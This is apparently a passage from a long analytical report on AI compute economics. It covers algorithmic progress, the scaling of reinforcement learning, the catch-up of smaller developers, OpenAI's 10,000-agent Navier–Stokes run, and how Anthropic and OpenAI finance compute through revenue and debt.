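But the 5,000-fold figure is unusually large. Compute growing fourfold a year would take six years to rise that much, and the data cover two and a half. They start with Meta's Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model than OpenAI's GPT-4, which had come out a few months earlier. They end with GPT-4.5, a very large model that was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart. If compute had grown fourfold a year between them, it would have risen about ninefold, and the split would again be close to half and half. The two studies therefore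 differ less on algorithms than on how fast the leaders' compute grew.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ mainly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, so the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this rate with two similar ones: a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the prices of open models.

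*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year in 2023–2025. The estimate is based on the model that had reached each level with the least training compute so far, and it includes improvements made after the initial training. This rate is more relevant for a follower trying to match a level already reached. It can be much higher than the rate at which the leader's methods improve, because a follower can learn from the leader's model and concentrate on making a small model good at known tasks.

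Hardware's contribution to progress, now about half, may shrink. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the leaders' training compute grew only that fast, it would contribute 0.15 units of progress a year under Ho and colleagues' formula, instead of 0.25. Total progress would fall from 0.55 to 0.45 units a year if algorithms kept improving at the same rate, but they might improve more slowly if their improvement depends on having more compute.

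### Inventions that pay off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study also led by Hans Gundlach, investigated which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain. The team took a small transformer, swapped one modern component at a time for its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than twofold. When the team tested the improvements together, including the switch to the transformer itself, the gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

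Even after the team added published estimates for inventions it had not tested, the total was below 100-fold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained. The team then trained transformers and LSTMs (the standard design before 2017) at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, and the team extrapolated that it would reach a factor of 352 at about 10²² operations, which was typical of notable models in 2023.

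Switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. This gain also grows with scale, because a developer who follows the wrong rule ends up further from the best split each time the compute budget grows. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same inventions give a total gain of only about 20-fold.

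As a result, algorithms can seem to improve even when nobody has invented anything. The team calculated that a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year simply because developers train on 4.1 times as much compute each year. The same series of models shows no growth in efficiency when measured against a slightly older transformer. Some of the progress that studies attribute to algorithms may therefore come from algorithms and hardware together.

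The 63% figure implies that the transformer's advantage grows as compute to the power of about 0.35. A project with ten times a rival's compute would gain 2.2 times as much from switching to transformers, which makes hardware more valuable. The larger project may also be more likely to find the next such invention, since a method that looks mediocre in a small experiment might be the best at full scale.

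*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this idea, in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 10 and A is 100. Capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400. If A were 5, capability would start at 50, and doubling T would raise it only to 100. So extra compute raises capability more in this model when good algorithms are plentiful. The simple arithmetic for a lead in time led to the opposite conclusion, but it assumed that a new algorithm multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor.

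The evidence for strong scale dependence is still limited because it relies on extrapolating from these small models across several orders of magnitude of compute. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains when the team varied the difference in exponents by 25% in either direction, but more careful tuning of large LSTMs might narrow the difference by more than that. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had reported that changes in exponents had a negligible effect, but it used statistical fits to published models instead of controlled experiments. The 2025 study also stops at 2023, so it does not cover newer training methods.

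Even if past inventions favored large scale, future ones need not. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers may have found algorithms that favor large scale because their compute was growing and they were looking for ways to use it. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find methods that help at a fixed scale.

### Reinforcement learning

The laws described so far apply to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since about 2024, companies have put much more compute into a later stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This stage produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

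Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) studying its returns, mostly on math problems. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-curve:

share solved = R + (A − R) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share solved at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and B is the curve's steepness. If B is 1, a run with ten times M delivers 91% of the possible gain and a run with a hundred times M delivers 99%. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, it closely predicted the second half.

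The ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that were ahead in short runs had lower ceilings and fell behind in long ones. Here, extra compute is less valuable when better methods are hard to find, because a leader stuck with one method soon gets close to its ceiling and a follower with less compute gets nearly as close. But the curve holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A larger model had a higher ceiling in the same study, and a company can also write harder problems, so a leader can use its compute in other ways.

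In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared reinforcement learning with letting a model think for longer. He read the slopes off charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Raising the score on a high-school math competition from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute to run the model, or about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

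Such poor returns mattered little at first because reinforcement learning started with a tiny amount of compute. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in that compute from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training. By July 2025, xAI was indicating that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which is out of reach.

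Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve results, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. That figure rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and OpenAI had little reason to train efficiently while the cost was so small. In Khatri and colleagues' results, the best method has more than twice the slope of a common older one.

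The slope is uncertain and has probably improved, but the point about the starting amount is much more certain. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, had already noted that compute for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every few months only until it became a large part of all training compute. After that, it could grow no faster than the total, at about fourfold a year. This matters for a company's lead because the early gains from reinforcement learning were open to anyone with a good pre-trained model and a modest number of chips, while later gains require a lot of hardware.

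### Whether small developers catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that diminishing returns will eventually make a large compute advantage nearly worthless. They compare two developers who each start in 2017 with a $1,000 training budget. The leader's budget grows 3.57-fold a year, while the "meek" developer's stays at $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year), so the meek developer's effective compute still grows almost fourfold a year.

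The table works out the gap from these growth rates and the 2022 scaling law.

| Years after the start | Leader's budget | Difference in loss | Meek model's reducible loss ÷ leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 7 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 19 |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps spending more. It shrinks because the leader is already close to the floor of 1.7, while the meek developer is still improving. With Kaplan's flatter exponent, the peak comes after about ten years.

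The last column shows the opposite trend. If errors are proportional to reducible loss, the meek model makes about twice as many errors as the leader's after three years and 19 times as many after fifteen. Whether the small developer is catching up therefore depends on whether users care about the difference in errors or the ratio.

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three researchers who wrote the original paper, generalized this point a year later. They proved that the gap must vanish on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without a maximum, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given a mild condition on how smoothly it grows). Ho and colleagues' scale grows with the logarithm of compute, so the leader's advantage on that scale keeps widening as long as the compute ratio does. The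 length of tasks a model can complete also has no maximum.

Benchmark scores do not settle whether models trained with less compute are catching up with the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that models sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had been closing the gap with the best models on MMLU-Pro. But when they used the size of open models as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. MMLU-Pro also has a maximum score, so models' scores would eventually converge anyway.

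Convergence on a bounded measure can still matter a great deal, because some abilities, including some dangerous ones, become useful once they pass a threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. Small developers reach the threshold after the leader does, and restricting their chips only delays them. The original argument also assumes that methods spread. If leaders keep their best methods secret, small developers catch up more slowly, but they still catch up eventually on bounded measures as long as some shared progress continues.

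In a competition, even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot. If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, a lead of a hundredth of a point is enough to win it. Few markets are that extreme, but *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a similar effect on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. With price and other features equal, an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplied a model's share of use by about fifteen. At that rate, an advantage of a tenth of a standard deviation would increase use by roughly 30%.

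Buyers also leave a model easily. A leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly because other companies released newer models. These figures probably overstate how fast large businesses with long contracts would switch, but they suggest that a company can't rely on one expensive training run for long and has to keep buying compute to stay ahead.

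The speed of the decline depended on the type of work. A leading model's share of tokens processed halved in about nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play, but did not decline in translation. Plausibly, this is because translation is close to a bounded task, where an older model is good enough, while programmers can always use a model that handles longer or harder jobs.

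## Ten thousand agents on one problem: what more running compute buys

A company can also get more out of a model it has already trained by using more compute to run it. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when about 10,000 copies of one model worked together on a famous mathematics problem.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. A solver can win by proving either of two statements that flows always stay smooth (A and B) or either of two that some flow breaks down (C and D).

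OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. It speeds up without limit as it shrinks, but its total energy stays finite. The proof is hard because the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous, yet must cancel exactly enough to keep the outside force smooth. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing machine-checkable proofs.

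OpenAI's researchers began the effort on September 1, after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few easier problems. They divided the agents (copies of the model that can run code and look things up) into groups whose members could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down with no outside force.

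OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also switched them to a newer version of the model during the run and used its coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's best ideas for later prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

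The credit is in dispute. The rumor was about unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. They had also used OpenAI's products, which raised the question of whether mathematicians can trust such tools with unfinished work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that OpenAI's own proofs are significantly different. But it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

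Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of nonstop work by one agent. The winning group's total was probably lower, because some agents joined partway through. The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens, or 41 tokens a second for each of 10,000 agents. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, about three per agent per hour.

OpenAI has not published an exact cost, but its executives told reporters it was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes part comes to $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent-hour. The internal model may be more expensive to run than Astra,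 but the public price probably includes some profit.

The run probably used only a small part of OpenAI's hardware. By the cautious version of the earlier estimate, 10,000 H100 chips can run about 30,000 copies of a model with 100 billion parameters. At that rate, 10,000 copies need about 3,300 chips. Even if the internal model needs ten times as many, 33,000 chips is about 2–6% of what each of the five leading developers had at the end of 2025.

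### Longer thinking and more copies

The two basic ways to use running compute on a problem are to let a single model think for longer, so that it can build on its earlier steps and correct its mistakes, and to run many copies at once. A single agent producing 41 tokens a second writes only 13 million tokens in 88 hours, so OpenAI must have run thousands of copies to use 130 billion tokens in that time.

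In the simplest kind of parallel work, the copies make separate attempts and never communicate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, 200 give 87% and 300 give 95%. Each further hundred adds less than the one before, even though the attempts are independent. Copies of one model do worse because they tend to have the same ideas and blind spots. If fifty agents try the same approach and it fails, they learn little more than one agent would. Growth models of research often represent this duplication by raising the number of researchers to a power below one.

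The other source of loss is the kind of serial bottleneck that Sandberg saw in AI research. A mathematician can't prove a theorem from a lemma (an intermediate result) before knowing what the lemma is. If a share s of the work is sequential and k agents divide the rest perfectly, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even a small sequential share severely limits what a large team can gain:

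| Sequential share of the work | Speedup with 100 agents | Speedup with 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 99 times |
| 0.1% | 91 times | 909 times |

Much of how OpenAI organized the run makes sense as a way to limit these losses. Giving groups different versions of the problem and encouraging different approaches reduces duplication. Messages and shared summaries let agents use each other's discoveries instead of repeating them. The Euler result was a sequential step, because the agents could start from it only after someone had found it.

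Mathematics suits this way of working because a proof is much easier to check than to find. If 9,999 attempts fail and one succeeds, a reliable checker can pick out the success. Without a checker, somebody has to choose among thousands of plausible answers, and a vote among the agents will favor the most common answer, even if it is wrong. Lean checked the Navier–Stokes proof only after the agents had found it, so they must have judged many intermediate ideas less formally.

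Some scientific work divides even more easily. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes agents searching in parallel through data from millions of brain cells. The leads they find still need laboratory experiments, which extra agents can't perform.

### Measured returns

Researchers measured the trade-off between training and running compute in board games before they measured it in language models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The programs searched possible continuations before each move, and longer searches took more running compute. Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the running compute, until there was almost no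 search left to remove.

A company pays to train a model once but pays to run it on every problem. Suppose Jones's ratio held for a model that cost $1 billion to train and $1 million to run on each hard problem. Spending $10 billion on training would cut the running cost to about $67,000 per problem, and the extra $9 billion would pay for itself after roughly 9,600 problems. If the company has only a few very hard problems, running the existing model for longer is much cheaper. Jones's ratio comes from Hex on a small board, which is far simpler than research, so it may not carry over. Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts implies a ratio more favorable to running compute, since ten times as much reinforcement learning was worth only about three times as much running compute.

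Results for teams of agents are mixed. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working independently with teams that shared a folder of files. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many tasks as about four times that number of independent agents, and the advantage grew with team size. Even so, the best team solved only about 8% of the tasks.

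In another test, agents tried to write the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits. Four agents working together got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four working separately and 2,461 for the best earlier solution. Park and colleagues also found that independent agents can do better when compute is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress. Agents on a team have to spend some of their compute reading each other's work, which helps only if that work contains something useful and the reader recognizes it.

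Teams can also do worse than a single agent. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* reports that teams did much better on tasks that divide easily, but sometimes did worse on sequential ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate well when one uses another like a tool, with a clear request and answer, but poorly as equals.

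In one of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to make a decision together. The evidence they all had pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. Azhar and Warren (2026) report in *Why one AI is better than four* that one agent given all the evidence almost always picked the right option. With most families of models, teams of four managed this only 17–36% of the time. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of runs, so the weakness isn't inherent in teams. This matters for research because a breakthrough often starts as something only one agent has noticed, though in mathematics that agent can at least support its claim with a proof.

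### Rising costs and falling prices

If performance rises with the logarithm of running compute, steady gains require exponentially growing costs. At the rate Ord read off OpenAI's charts, a user who pays $1 to score 20% on a math competition would pay $100 to score 80%, and would have to pay that again for the next set of problems.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam applies the same objection to parallel agents, arguing that more agents mostly add speed and that gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows. As evidence of diminishing returns more generally, he notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship were causal and steady, doubling the tokens would increase the number of experiments by about 7%.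 But experiments also need chips, so a lack of research compute may partly explain the small rise in experiments.

The usual reply is that prices fall. OpenAI's Noam Brown called the Navier–Stokes run a "very expensive process" but said that running costs tend to drop as companies become more efficient, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* (2026). If the price of a given result falls by two-thirds each year, as one estimate based on open models suggests, a $6.5 million run would cost $100,000 in a little under four years.

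Falling compute prices make a given result affordable, but they don't change the relative cost of the next one. A step that takes 100 times as much running compute as the last still costs 100 times as much after prices fall. Rivals get cheaper computing too, so a leader with ten times their running budget can still run ten times as many agents.

### Scale or a better model

The Navier–Stokes run doesn't show how much of the success came from using 10,000 agents, because OpenAI also had a better model. In August 2026, OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's solutions to ten open problems. Brown said then that the company had tried Millennium problems without success but hadn't spent much on each one (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). A few weeks later, OpenAI spent far more and used a model it described as "significantly more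 capable". Nobody has published the result of running 10,000 copies of Astra on Navier–Stokes, or 100 copies of the newer model.

In October, OpenAI released hundreds of math papers by an internal model, apparently the newer model or a later version of it (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Most came from one prompt to one agent rather than a swarm, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service.

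*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, of which OpenAI counts 63% as fully solved. If the failed attempts cost about as much as the successful ones, the whole effort cost between $0.4 million and $4 million, less than the $6.5 million estimated for Navier–Stokes alone. Once OpenAI had this model, it could spend a few million dollars either on hundreds of results or on one exceptionally hard problem.

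Some problems evidently need more than the standard amount of compute. One of the most important October results was a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI did not obtain it by the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours.

In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomials, but it implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that its research system ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model and completed a proof on the third day. Lean accepted that proof, and the system later improved the result twice.

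That is nearly as long as the Navier–Stokes run, but PSI's announcement gives no cost or number of agents to compare with OpenAI's. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, does not know how much of the success was due to PSI's system and how much to Anthropic's model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he was surprised that OpenAI's October results didn't include a proof and assumed OpenAI had tried to find one. If so, several days of one strong model in PSI's system succeeded where a few hours of another strong model had not. The difference could be due to the models, the amount of compute or the way PSI organized the search.

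PSI, a startup with access to one of the best models, settled a question that had been open for more than 15 years, which makes it less likely that only the richest companies can do this kind of work. But PSI depended on Anthropic for that access. If Anthropic had refused a rival, the rival could not have made up for the lack of access by renting more chips unless it had a model nearly as good.

### What the richer project can do with the same model

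Suppose two projects have the model OpenAI used, but one can run 10,000 agents and the other only 1,000. If the work divides perfectly, the smaller project needs 880 hours instead of 88, so it finishes 33 days later. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, the gap is narrower, because the smaller project has less duplication. For example, if the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the number of agents, the smaller project needs about 278 hours and finishes about eight days later.

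So on a single problem of this size, the richer project mainly gains speed, as Naam argues. Speed can be decisive when being first matters most, as in making a mathematical discovery or finding a security flaw before an attacker does. It also helps when each result is an input to the next project, as in AI research.

The richer project can also explore more widely. OpenAI started on all the open Millennium problems at once and concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result suggested it was promising. With a tenth of the agents, it would have had to drop most of the problems at the start or give each far fewer agents. It might then have abandoned Navier–Stokes before learning it was within reach.

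For still larger searches, the delay can put a result out of the poorer project's reach. If a problem needs ten times as many agent-hours as Navier–Stokes and the work divides perfectly, the richer project needs 37 days and the poorer one needs a year. A much better model will probably arrive within that year, so the poorer project would do better to wait for it than to start. If models improve more slowly, the poorer project has to wait longer, which makes an advantage in running compute worth more.

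## Anthropic and OpenAI: turning revenue into compute

A company also earns money by running its compute, and it can spend that money on more chips and a better model to sell. Lenders and investors speed this up by letting the company spend money it expects to earn later. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone through several rounds of this since 2023, and enough is now known about their finances to estimate how much compute a dollar of revenue buys.

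### The record from 2023 to 2026

Analysts usually track fast-growing companies by annualized revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue reached $105 billion in August 2026, about 50 times its level at the start of 2024, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). The table shows each company's revenue alongside Epoch AI's figures for the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses, a rough measure of compute.

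| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualized revenue | – | $5.5 billion | $21 billion | over $40 billion |
| Anthropic, annualized revenue | – | $1 billion | $9 billion | $65 billion |
| Both companies | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | $105 billion |
| OpenAI, power capacity | 0.2 gigawatts | 0.6 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts | – |
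| Anthropic, power capacity | – | – | 1.4 gigawatts | – |

OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2024 and 2025 is the combined figure minus Anthropic's. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, but the figure for Anthropic is OpenAI's estimate, from an internal memo.

Newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity use. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had a million or more by then. Together the two companies were using 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute. Much of the rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other kinds of AI.

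Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You shows in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. OpenAI spent a reported $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

Rising revenue can change such plans within months. In April 2026 the two companies expected to spend nearly $65 billion combined that year, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Whizy Kim's *The great compute crunch* (2026). OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion of that, which implies about $15 billion for Anthropic. By the end of September, Anthropic had spent roughly $19 billion.

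### What a megawatt earns

Dylan Patel, who heads the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that compute usually costs $10–15 million a year per megawatt. He said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million a year for each megawatt serving customers. At those figures, each dollar spent on compute to serve customers brings in between $3.30 and $5 of revenue.

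The return depends heavily on the price of compute. The table keeps revenue at $50 million and raises the price.

| Yearly price of a megawatt | Revenue per dollar of running compute | Surplus per megawatt serving customers | Revenue per dollar of all compute, if 40% serves customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5.00 | $40 million | $2.00 |
| $15 million | $3.33 | $35 million | $1.33 |
| $25 million | $2.00 | $25 million | $0.80 |
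| $50 million | $1.00 | none | $0.40 |

The last column matters because, by Patel's estimate, the companies use only about 40% of their compute to serve customers, with about 50% going to research and 10% to developing finished models. A company that earns $50 million from each megawatt serving customers therefore earns $20 million per megawatt overall, so its revenue covers its compute only if it pays an average of $20 million per megawatt or less. It would still gain from renting one more megawatt at $25 million and selling everything that megawatt produced. But if all its compute cost that much, it would need outside money to keep its research going.

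Patel also gave $30–40 million as the current revenue per megawatt, which would lower every return in the table by 20–40%.

The same column shows how fast a company could grow if it had to pay for each year's compute out of the previous year's revenue and had no other costs. It could at most double its compute if compute cost $10 million per megawatt, or add a third at $15 million. Both companies were growing faster than that. Patel expected each to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from 2 or a little less at the start. This was possible only because revenue per megawatt was rising and others were paying for much of the hardware.

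### Anthropic's filed results

Anthropic's accounts became public when it prepared to sell shares on the stock market. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It still had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

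Anthropic can earn a fourfold return on the compute that serves customers and still make a loss. If 40% of its compute spending went on serving customers, that was about $4 billion, and each of those dollars brought in about $4.25. Anthropic spent roughly another $6 billion on compute for research and training, and about $7.5 billion on staff and everything else. Research compute counts as an expense in the quarter when the company uses it, so money reinvested in better models never appears as profit.

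The 40% share assumed for 2026 is in line with 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion that year on serving customers and $4.1 billion on research and training compute, so serving customers took about 40% of the total. Revenue was $4.5 billion, or about $1.70 for each dollar spent on serving customers. If the share stayed the same in 2026, that return more than doubled in less than a year.

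Anthropic returned to a loss because of two unusual costs. One was a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations. The other was $5.0 billion for compute rented under short-term contracts, about half of its compute spending for the quarter. Anthropic described the prices as significantly higher than those in its multi-year contracts, but didn't publish the difference. If it paid twice the long-term price, the same compute under long-term contracts would have cost $2.5 billion less, and the company would have had an operating profit of about $1.9 billion.

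Competition also reduced the surplus. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts lowered revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Excluding stock-based pay and the charitable charge, Anthropic's operating profit was 15% of revenue, down from 19%.

Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and had operating losses of about $1.3 billion, so revenue paid for nearly all of its running costs. By October it had raised $141 billion from investors and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Anthropic rents most of its hardware, so someone else has to buy it first.

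### Borrowing against future revenue

In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was still below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for that plan. Lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before most of that year's jump in Anthropic's revenue.

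The largest part is $34.5 billion for just over a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. They lend to a company set up only for this deal, which buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans with interest. The racks are collateral, so the lenders can claim them if Anthropic stops paying.

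Lenders know little about how Anthropic would do in a bad year, so the chip company Broadcom, which gains from TPU sales, guarantees most of the debt. After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom pays the first two groups in the table whatever they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Protection |
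|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Broadcom's guarantee |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom's guarantee |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None from Broadcom, and repayment only after A1 and A2 |

This is called vendor-supported financing, since a supplier uses its good credit to help a customer buy. Broadcom doesn't have to provide $30 billion itself, and its exposure falls as Anthropic makes its payments. The lenders also pay out in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the amount they have at risk is never much more than the value of the equipment backing it.

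A similar arrangement pays for the buildings. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, which runs AI data centers, will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner, still carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because construction could run late and Google's support has limits.

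The debt for chips and buildings together is roughly $45 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, so at that rate it would have needed almost six years to save for one gigawatt. If the lease instead repays all the chip debt in five equal yearly payments at about 6% interest, it costs Anthropic about $8.2 billion a year. Rent and electricity bring the total close to Patel's $10–15 million per megawatt. At his highest revenue figure, a gigawatt divided in the usual proportions would earn $20 billion a year. Anthropic can therefore pay for the chips out of what they earn, as long as customers keep paying that much.

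The gap between 8.5% and 5.75% gives an idea of how cautious lenders are. Broadcom's guarantee accounts for at most those 2.75 percentage points, and probably less, because the B lenders are also repaid after the others. If Anthropic had paid 8.5% on the whole amount, its yearly payments would have been about 7% higher, a small increase compared with the revenue from a gigawatt. Caution may affect how much lenders offer more than what they charge, since only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion came without a guarantee.

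Other suppliers invest directly. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's compute, and Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic with an option to add up to $20 billion (Axios, *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Anthropic will likely use part of Amazon's investment to rent compute from Amazon.

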